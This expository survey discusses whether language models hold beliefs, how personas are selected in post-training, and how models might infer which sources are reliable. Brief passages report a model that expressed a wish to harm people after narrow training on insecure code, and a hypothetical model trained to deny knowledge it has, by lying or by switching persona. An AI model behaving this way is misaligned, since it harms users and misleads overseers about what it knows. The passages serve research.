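Andreas concludes that the encyclopedia network as a whole is not an agent with beliefs. It generates text in which a proposition is asserted in one article and denied in the next, and it has no default view of its own. He extends the point to models trained on real text written by people with incompatible beliefs. On his account, beliefs exist only for the particular agents the model imitates in a given context.

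Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some critics' argument that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for believing truths, yet people believe many truths because this helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might similarly keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text.

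One proposal sets four standards for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy.** What researchers read from the representation should mostly be true on subjects where they expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence.** If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also cover combinations of claims, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
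- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and people.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text, in the way that an agent relies on beliefs.

No single standard is enough to show that a model represents the world rather than popular opinion. A representation of what most Westerners believe could be both accurate and coherent on the questions researchers usually test, because researchers choose settled facts that most people accept. This is a serious possibility for a model trained to predict what people write. A record of the world and a record of popular opinion would differ on common misconceptions.

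Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any existing model meets the standards, and they cite some weak evidence against uniformity. They were not answering Andreas, and the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a network stores Canberra as the capital of Australia and uses this both to complete an atlas and to predict how often a careless blogger will get it right. Its output would include both Canberra and Sydney, and so would show no settled opinion, as Andreas says. The stored fact could still meet all four standards if the network treated other facts the same way.

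Whether that fact counts as a belief depends partly on what a belief is. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information about the world is not enough, because beliefs differ from other representations in the standard by which they count as correct. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken, for example, but a novelist who imagines this has made no mistake. Next-token prediction doesn't supply this standard directly, since its loss depends only on the text. Herrmann and Levinstein's point about evolution suggests that this needn't be decisive, because what a system is selected for doesn't settle what its internal states do.

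For prediction, it is useful to know whether a network keeps a record of the actual world that stays the same when it switches between writers. The encyclopedia experiment can't show this, because its writers shared no actual world.

### Three layers in one story

Characters in a story can hold beliefs that differ from the writer's. A predictor may therefore need three distinct things: what the writer believes, what a character believes, and what the passage treats as true.

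A test of how models understand stories includes one about Noor, a barista. A customer asks for a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy and not looking, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces it with almond milk. In the story, the pitcher now contains almond milk, but Noor believes it contains oat milk. The writer presumably believes that neither Noor nor the pitcher exists, but does have beliefs about milk, allergies and cafés. The table shows invented continuations of the story.

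| Possible next sentence | What a model needs in order to predict it |
|---|---|
| Noor hands over the cup and says, "Here's your oat milk cappuccino." | Noor's belief about the pitcher |
| The customer, who is allergic to almonds, starts to cough. | What the passage treats as so |
| The foam collapses, because almond milk never holds its shape. | The writer's belief about almond milk |

The layers can also coincide. An honest encyclopedia article has no characters, and it states as fact what its writer believes. But if Noor's coworker lied about the same events in a letter to the manager, the letter would describe them differently from how the coworker believed they happened.

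GPT-3 could sometimes distinguish a character's beliefs from the facts. Andreas gave it a passage in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the passage described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the passage described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then added that this was incorrect.

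*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested whether a network represents these layers internally. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open chat model, stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and another whether the main character believed it.

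Many heads carried the first kind of information. Most carried nothing useful about the character's belief, but probes on a group in the middle layers could identify it with over 80% accuracy. A head that tracked only the contents of the pitcher couldn't have allowed this, because Noor sees the swap in only half the stories, so the contents alone would give the right answer about her belief only half the time. The network had to combine what happened with whether Noor saw it.

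Zhu and colleagues then altered the activations while the model answered questions about what the characters believed. Each question had two options, and each story came in two versions, one in which the character saw the change and one in which they didn't. The table shows the results when they pushed the activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false". It includes a second small model (DeepSeek-7B) and GPT-4 for comparison.

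| Model | Correct when the character saw the change (%) | Correct when the character did not (%) | Both versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, altered | 63 | 74 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

Without the intervention, Mistral-7B did worse than guessing on stories where the character missed the change, because it usually answered with what was true in the story. The intervention doubled its score on those stories. Changing the same heads at random, or pushing the activations only towards "the character believes this", had almost no effect. The direction that helped contrasted the character's belief with the facts of the story. In DeepSeek-7B, however, the share of stories with both versions correct hardly changed, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with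 another.

Zhu and colleagues describe the information about what is true in the story as the model's own belief. This conflates two of the layers, the story and the actual world. The probe showed that the network tracked what was true in the story, but Noor's pitcher doesn't exist, and the experiment didn't involve any real-world facts. To separate the layers, researchers could use a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia and a character wrongly thinks it is Melbourne. A network that kept all three layers separate would represent the capital as Melbourne for the character, Sydney for the story and Canberra for the actual world.

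### Persona selection

A base model can continue a text as almost any writer or character, but chat assistants usually answer in one recognisable voice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Users of a chat assistant are mainly talking to this character.

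They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. Their version predicts that when developers train a model to give a certain answer, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would give it. In terms of the mixture rule, each training example is evidence about which character the Assistant is.

Some odd experimental results fit this prediction. A model trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it also began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because following an instruction is not a sign of malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also produced the claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The bird names were evidence about when the speaker lived, even though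 they contained no information about American states.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* supports the same idea, drawing on a theory from clinical psychology that people's core beliefs about themselves organise how they react to events. This 2026 study trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on brief reactions that stem from one of six such beliefs. On parts of a clinical questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, the models' answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards the belief behind the reactions. Becoming generally more positive or negative did not explain the shift. Training seems to have taken the models backwards along Andreas's chain, from what a character says to what the character believes.

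Evidence from inside networks supports the same view. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a pattern in the activations, called a feature, that strongly controlled the bad behaviour produced by narrow training. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction was already present in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

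Much of this evidence concerns results that were already known, and such results can often be explained after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious programmers, so if the model had merely become careless, persona selection could have explained that too. The bird names are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because far more nineteenth-century writers than modern ones would use them. Publishing predictions before running the experiments would be a better test.

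Marks and colleagues discuss mistakes that look unlike those of any human character, such as a model saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare these to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Both are consistent with the view that the text is an author's attempt to portray a character. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute by pointing to errors, since almost any strange answer could be a failed portrayal.

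They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the network might have goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator, so that every goal in its output belongs to some character. They think more post-training could make assistants less like any persona from the pretraining text, although they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

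One of their experiments is evidence against the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model complete the user's report of the result. In one example, it gave 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the message, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant prefers, so post-training had changed what the model predicted about events in another speaker's message.

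### Which speaker's world an assistant reports

If persona selection is right, a model asked for the capital of Australia after post-training gives the answer that the Assistant persona would give. Post-training rewards accurate and helpful answers, so it favours a knowledgeable and honest persona. In the earlier example with three sources, a model with no other context gave Canberra a probability of 0.69. Suppose post-training raised the weight of sources that answer like reference works from 0.5 to 0.95, leaving 0.04 for the careless posts and 0.01 for the old documents. The probability of Canberra would then rise to about 0.95.

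Selecting a speaker doesn't guarantee that the speaker is right. Even a sincere Assistant will repeat a myth if the network has stored it as the answer that most of its sources share. The selected speaker can also know less than the network does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know the results, although the network still contains them.

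An assistant also has to report other people's beliefs without replacing them with its own. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this in fifteen models in *Belief in the Machine*. In one question, a user says they believe that cracking knuckles leads to arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true, but GPT-4o replied that this couldn't be determined. On average, the models correctly confirmed that a user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. For false beliefs held by a third person, they were right 80.7% of the time.

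The gap between the last two figures suggests that the models could often represent a false belief but had particular trouble attributing it to the user. Post-training may be responsible, because it teaches assistants to correct users' mistakes, so a question that repeats a mistake may prompt a correction. Suzgun and colleagues' results don't test that explanation, and newer models may do better. Comparing base models with the assistants made from them would show whether the difficulty existed before post-training selected a speaker.

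## Working out who is reliable from agreement alone

Post-training can select a knowledgeable persona only if the network already distinguishes, in some form, between writers who are usually right and writers who aren't. Training text doesn't mark which claims are true. But when several writers make claims about the same questions, the pattern of their agreements can be enough to work out how accurate each writer is, even without knowing any of the answers.

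### Three writers and no answer key

Suppose three writers each answer yes or no to the same long list of questions. Writer 1 is right with probability *p*₁, whether the true answer is yes or no, and likewise for the others. Their errors are independent. Two writers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree with probability

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Now let *c* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a writer who guesses and 1 for a writer who is always right. Putting *p* = (1 + *c*)/2 into the formula and simplifying gives

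2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂.

Anyone can find the left side by counting agreements. Three writers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve writer 1 and dividing by the third leaves

*c*₁² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

For example, writers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have *c* values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. From these three rates alone, we can calculate the pairwise products of the *c* values, which are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first writer, *c*² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so *c* is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two.

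Two writers would not be enough, because an agreement of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also fits one perfect writer and one who is right 74% of the time. The writers must also answer many of the same questions. With 100 shared questions, the product of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the estimate could easily be near zero. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.01. Few pairs of individual writers on the web share that many questions, but whole publications or genres might.

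The formula gives the square of *c*, so it doesn't determine its sign. Writers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with one another as often as the three in the example, because two writers agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that most writers do better than chance. That assumption is easy to accept for the capital of France but less so for the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

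### Writers who copy

The assumption that errors are independent fails much more often. Suppose the first writer has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other two 0.6, but the third copies some of the second's answers. The table shows what the method returns.

| How often writer 3 copies writer 2 | True accuracies | Agreements (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | Accuracies the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
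| Never | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.52 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 |
| On one question in eight | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Always | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.58, 0.58, 1 | 0.58, 1, 1 |

When the third writer copies everything, the method rates both mediocre writers as perfect and the good writer as little better than a guesser. Even copying one answer in eight makes all three pairs agree equally often, so the method can no longer distinguish the good writer from the others.

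Writers can also make the same error without having read one another, as when people name Sydney as the capital of Australia. A common wrong rule therefore has the same effect as copying. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a similar effect in small networks trained on contradictory text. Correct answers got 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, but 48.8% when the errors followed one false rule.

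In each case, the method finds the hidden answers that best explain who agrees with whom. These are the true answers when sources make errors independently, but enough copying makes the method find whatever the copiers wrote. The calculation with ten sources had the same weakness, because the shared answer that saved the most space could be a myth.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The best-known version of this idea comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, in which observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. They replaced each observer's single accuracy with a table of the probability of each recorded answer for each true answer. The table can handle questions with more than two answers, and it can describe a doctor who often misses an illness but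 rarely diagnoses it in a healthy patient.

We could easily estimate these tables from the true answers, or the reverse, but we know neither, so the algorithm alternates between estimating each. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for software that combines answers from crowd workers, describes the two steps. The first uses the current tables to calculate the probability of each possible true answer to each question. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the tables and how common each true answer is.

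We can follow this procedure with the writers whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, using one accuracy for each instead of a full table and assuming that half the true answers are yes. We start by treating the majority's answer as true. The writers agree with the majority 88%, 86% and 70% of the time, so these are the first estimates of their accuracies. The estimates are in the right order, but the weakest writer's is too high, partly because each writer's own vote counts towards the majority. The next round lowers that estimate to about 0.63. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and further rounds bring all three estimates towards the true values, though the first two take many more rounds to get there.

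The accuracies also change how we should count votes. If the first writer answers yes and the other two answer no, the first writer's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other two answers divide them by 4 and by 1.5. Starting from even odds, this gives 1.5 to 1, so there is a 60% chance that the first writer is right despite being outvoted.

Dawid and Skene's model is a special case of the mixture in which every source's text depends on a shared state of the world *w*. In their model, *w* is the list of true answers, and each observer's table describes how that observer reports them. As with the tally of testimony in the trial transcript, a language model could make the same predictions without running this algorithm. The language model's problem is also harder, because it often has to infer who is writing, while the statistician knows which observer gave each answer.

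### Learning which tag to believe

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests a simpler version of the question, in which every claim carries a label for its source. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random string, or alias, and finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages.

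The first stage contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". It also contained separate documents that each defined an alias, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did. For example, if the second tag introduced "abc is Socrates", the answers about abc described somebody else.

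The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and all of them were correct. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because that stage had no questions, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. What the model had learned about the tags in the first stage must have changed what it learned from later documents.

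The effect depended on how informative the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored them. When the first tag was right for 95% of its aliases and the second for 5%, the tag influenced the model more than the evidence about each alias did. The model absorbed false definitions with the first tag more than true definitions with the second, even though the training answers showed which definitions were true. The effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

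Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain one result that doesn't fit the others. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag rather than to favour the reliable one, although it did better with the reliable tag than the new one when they trained it on both stages together.

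The tags could plausibly work in two ways. The model might remember which source a claim came from and consult this when it answers, or the tag might affect how the model stores the claim. In the standard set-up, linear probes on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, which is evidence against the first account. There was also some evidence for the second. After the first stage, the update that training would make for a definition was closer in direction to the update for the matching answers if the definition had the reliable tag. If the second account is right, a document from a source with a good record would change the model's later answers more, although the model might not remember where it learned the claim.

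Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used named sources. They invented 60 chatbots and had two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's or the other's. After finetuning the largest GPT-3 model on this text, they asked it what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

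| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews (%) | Share of the model's answers that matched TechNews (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

The model could have reached 92% without overestimating TechNews's reliability. If it gave the TechNews description a probability of 0.75 and always chose the likelier answer, it would match TechNews every time. The 60% in the last row is harder to interpret because the two outlets were equally reliable there. It could be noise, or the model may have favoured TechNews because the name suggests expertise on chatbots. TechNews was the more reliable outlet in every other row, so swapping the names would help show whether the name had an effect.

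The test also required only recall. Berglund and colleagues tried a version in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, and the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as cases where the model observes the answers and infers a source's reliability as the explanation for them. This interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't a replication, and neither result seems to have been replicated independently. Both results also come from small artificial datasets and models that are now old.

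### How far this resembles the agreement method

In both experiments, some of the text serves as an answer key. The questions and answers about aliases and the extra descriptions of chatbots are untagged, so the model can score each source against them. Dawid and Skene's method works without an answer key.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the unlabelled text is only more text. If the unlabelled text has a *c* value of *c*₀ and its errors are independent of a source's errors, the source's agreement with it, *a*, satisfies 2*a* − 1 = *c*₀*c*. As long as *c*₀ is above zero, the sources that agree with the unlabelled text most often are also the most accurate. A model that learns to favour those sources therefore ranks them correctly without information about how accurate any of them is. If the unlabelled text is wrong more often than right, the ranking is reversed. Krasheninnikov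 and colleagues raise a related worry that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent with everything else.

A closer test would give a model several tagged sources that overlap on many questions, with no untagged answers. If the model then favoured the most accurate source on new questions, it would be using something like the agreement method. Adding two sources that copy each other would show whether it also makes the same mistake.

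The algebra also assumes that a writer is equally accurate on all questions, whereas a good medical site may be poor on history. Joshi and colleagues studied whether a network can use a source's reliability on one topic to infer its reliability on another. They trained small transformers on equations that each began with a token identifying the source. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. In one corpus, two sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other corpus, each source was truthful about a separate set of operators.

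A linear probe could predict whether the network was about to give a true answer, even for operators the probe hadn't been trained on, but this was harder in the second corpus. Joshi and colleagues also added new sources that appeared in the training text with only some of the operators. When truthful sources formed a group, the network gave true answers higher probability for the more truthful new sources. Without such a group, the results varied widely. Knowing that a source is right about one subject therefore helps predict whether it is right about another only if sources in the training text tend to be reliable across subjects.

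The first corpus also has the sign ambiguity. Two sources mostly use one set of meanings and two mostly use the other, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave a corpus of the same kind. The network could learn that there are two groups of sources, but only the researchers' labels identify the truthful one. In real text, a model might identify it from the size of the groups or from records such as football scores. Most claims on the web also lack a token identifying their source, but a model may be able to judge a claim by the text around it if true statements tend to appear near other true ones.

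These findings can be reconciled with Negation Neglect, in which models adopted claims despite heavy warnings that they were false. In the experiments with aliases and chatbots, thousands of other documents, or at least dozens of other cases, showed what a tag implied, while nothing else in the Ed Sheeran documents depended on the warnings. The alias effect was also small, and the model partly absorbed even the definitions from the tag that was always wrong.

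A model may have information about a source's reliability and still fail to use it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that attributes altered answers to real news sites. It distinguishes models that misjudge a site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but make too little use of that judgement. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a topic from two sources in the prompt while ignoring the unreliable one. None could keep the unreliable source out of its summaries entirely.

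### Telling the model where text comes from

If models can learn from tags, developers could put each document's web address in front of it during pretraining. The clearest controlled evidence that this might help comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which measured how many bits of factual knowledge a network stores per parameter. The facts were invented details about invented people, such as birthdays and employers.

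In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which described people who each came up 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the amount the network stored about the people in the useful biographies by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2. When those people came up 300 times instead of 100, the junk cut the amount stored by a factor of 3 without the token and had no effect with it.

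The network learned that text after the token was worth storing, without being told what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that domain names such as wikipedia.org could do the same for real text. But the junk in this experiment was useless to store because the people in it hardly ever came up again, not because it was false. Junk made up of biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. The token therefore marked facts that would recur, and such facts can include popular myths.

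Later tests used real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves the address out of the loss. The last 10% uses documents without addresses, because models trained only with addresses perform worse when a prompt doesn't have one. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens scored as well on average across nine tasks as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

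The same study found no noticeable speed-up from labels for a document's quality, topic or format. This is surprising if addresses help by showing which documents are good, since a quality score gives that information most directly. Perhaps a model can already judge quality and topic from the text, while an address identifies a particular source and links all its documents. The scores are also only automatic estimates of quality and may have little to do with accuracy.

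Labels can make a model worse at working out the source for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings out of nested parts. This made it possible to check whether a model had inferred the hidden structure behind a text. With short prompts, models trained with metadata inferred this structure less accurately than models trained without metadata. With long prompts, they inferred it about as well and performed better on downstream tasks.

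In terms of the mixture rule, a label gives the model the posterior over sources directly, so the model gets less practice at inferring it from a few words. This weakness would matter most for ordinary questions to a chat assistant, which are usually short and come with no web address. Scores on general tasks can't show whether addresses make a model more likely to repeat what accurate sites claim. Researchers could test this by training a model on sites that disagree about invented facts, giving some sites a better record of accuracy than others, and then asking about those facts with no address in the prompt.

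## Falsehoods that are consistent, frequent or well written

Even without source tags, a model can learn from how many documents repeat each version of a claim, what style those documents use, and whether the wrong versions follow a pattern. Researchers have varied these features separately, mostly with invented facts or simple mathematics, to find out when a model trained on contradictory text favours the correct version.

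### Random errors and a single false rule

Krestnikov built training sets from 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring expressions and solving equations. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution that contains an error. A transformer that only reproduced frequencies would therefore give correct and wrong solutions equal probability.

The usual test of whether a model favors the truth counts how often it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This test overstates how strongly the model favors the truth. Suppose half the documents about 7 × 8 give the answer as 56, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, although the wrong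 answers together are as probable as the correct one.

Krestnikov's solution is to add up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong)).

A model that copies the frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The two measures gave very different results for an 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors. It preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, but the correct solution's share was only 59.0%.

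The table gives this share for different kinds of error. The larger models trained on a bigger collection that did not include their test problems.

| How the training text chooses its errors | 3.5M to 86M parameters (%) | 418M to 3.08B parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.6 to 59.0 | 54.5 to 56.8 |
| By one false rule for each type of problem | 43.5 to 48.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| By a digit visible in the problem | not tested | 43.1 to 44.7 |

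The low shares in the smallest models probably reflect poor arithmetic. A model with 3.5 million parameters put about a third of its probability on wrong answers even when its training text contained no false rule. With one false rule, the shares fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and each extra token lowers the probability of a string. Among solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. The models showed a modest preference for correct solutions over scattered errors, but no preference for them over these consistent errors.

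In the last row, each wrong answer comes from a fixed table and depends on the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, every product whose first number ends in 3 might come out 7 too high. A model can learn this pattern, and the correct share fell below 50%. But when Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit selects, the correct one still got 65.1% of the probability at 474 million parameters. The share may have fallen because the models moved towards the false system or because they became less sure of the arithmetic, and the results don't show which.

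One consistent error was an exception. When the false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, the correct version's share was still 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but perhaps the ordinary multiplications elsewhere in the solutions counted against the false one.

The first version of *Truth as a Compression Artifact* argued that models favour correct answers because these compress better, since one rule covers all of them while each random error needs separate storage. The main evidence was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the training text drew on two false rules instead of one. Krestnikov withdraws this argument in the latest version because the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. A second experiment, which progressively lengthened a single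 false rule, failed in the same way. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that consistent errors push models below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every size. Compression is now only the paper's motivation, despite its title. These experiments therefore give no direct support to the idea that training favours a shared answer because it saves space.

Krestnikov worked alone, with models far smaller than commercial ones, and almost entirely on mathematics. In a 413-million-parameter model of an older design, the advantage over random errors nearly vanished, at 51.2%. One test used ordinary prose, consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs. This pairwise score is fair because each paragraph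 had only one false version.

### How a model can beat the writers it imitates

Random errors spread probability over many wrong answers. This makes pairwise scores misleading, but it also helps a model give correct answers, because the correct one can be the most probable without gaining any probability. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%.

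In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this lets a model outperform everyone who wrote its training data. A model that perfectly imitates a group can't outperform its best member if each member is equally likely to answer any given question, because the model's accuracy is then the average of the members' accuracies.

The result changes if the program that generates text uses a low temperature, a setting that favours likely tokens. At temperature *τ*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose every writer gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six wrong answers. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01),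 or about 0.73. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 1, so the output is almost always the writers' most common answer, which here is the right one.

The writers can also be strong in different areas. Suppose three writers each know a different third of a subject and guess among four options on the rest. Each scores 50% overall. On any question, their answers average to a probability of 1/2 for the correct option and 1/6 for each of the others, so a model that always picks the most probable option is right every time.

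The vote fails if too many writers make the same mistake. In the earlier example of careless posts, Canberra had a probability of 0.50 and Sydney 0.45, so at a very low temperature even a model that imitates these writers always answers Canberra. If six writers in every hundred switched from Canberra to Sydney, the same model would always answer Sydney. Low temperature therefore removes scattered mistakes, but it makes the model always repeat a mistake that is more common than the right answer.

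Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small transformers on records of online games between people rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500 points. The models trained on the two weaker groups played at a rating of around 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, where it moved probability away from blunders.

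The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players resemble better players who make random slips, while stronger players' errors are less varied. Moves in common positions did become less diverse as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation, but comparing three groups of players can't rule out others.

Their proof also assumes that each writer is equally likely to write about any question. On the web, chemists write more about chemistry than other people do, so a model that infers who is writing might outperform any single writer even without a low temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection" and distinguish it from removing scattered errors. They add a third way for a model to outperform its writers, which is generalising to new skills.

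### Frequency, style and spelling

Counting votes favors whichever version more documents repeat. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's training data followed a consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a 36.1% share at 86 million parameters, whereas copying the frequencies would give 20%.

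Frequency matters in ordinary pretraining too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in every language tested, how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. This relationship emerged early in training and strengthened later.

The order in which a fact is stated also matters. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models recognise a fact more readily when its subject is common in the training text and its object is rare than when the same fact is stated in reverse. For example, a model might accept "Canberra has a suburb called Giralang" more readily than "Giralang is a suburb of Canberra". Neither study compared true claims with false ones, but their results suggest that a model can favour a myth over its correction because fewer documents contain the correction, or because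 the correction starts from a less familiar name.

When two conflicting versions of a fact are equally frequent in training text, their style can affect which one a model gives the higher probability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each, in different styles. The two biographies disagreed about birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. The researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on both versions and then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts.

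| Styles compared | Facts on which the model favoured the first style (%) |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media and novel | 50.2 |

Pairwise scoring is fair here too, because the model saw the same number of biographies of each person in each style. The effect varied a lot between kinds of fact, with correct spelling winning 74.5% of the comparisons for birth dates but only 48.1% for subjects of study. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test statements were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and in a family of English models this preference grew with model size.

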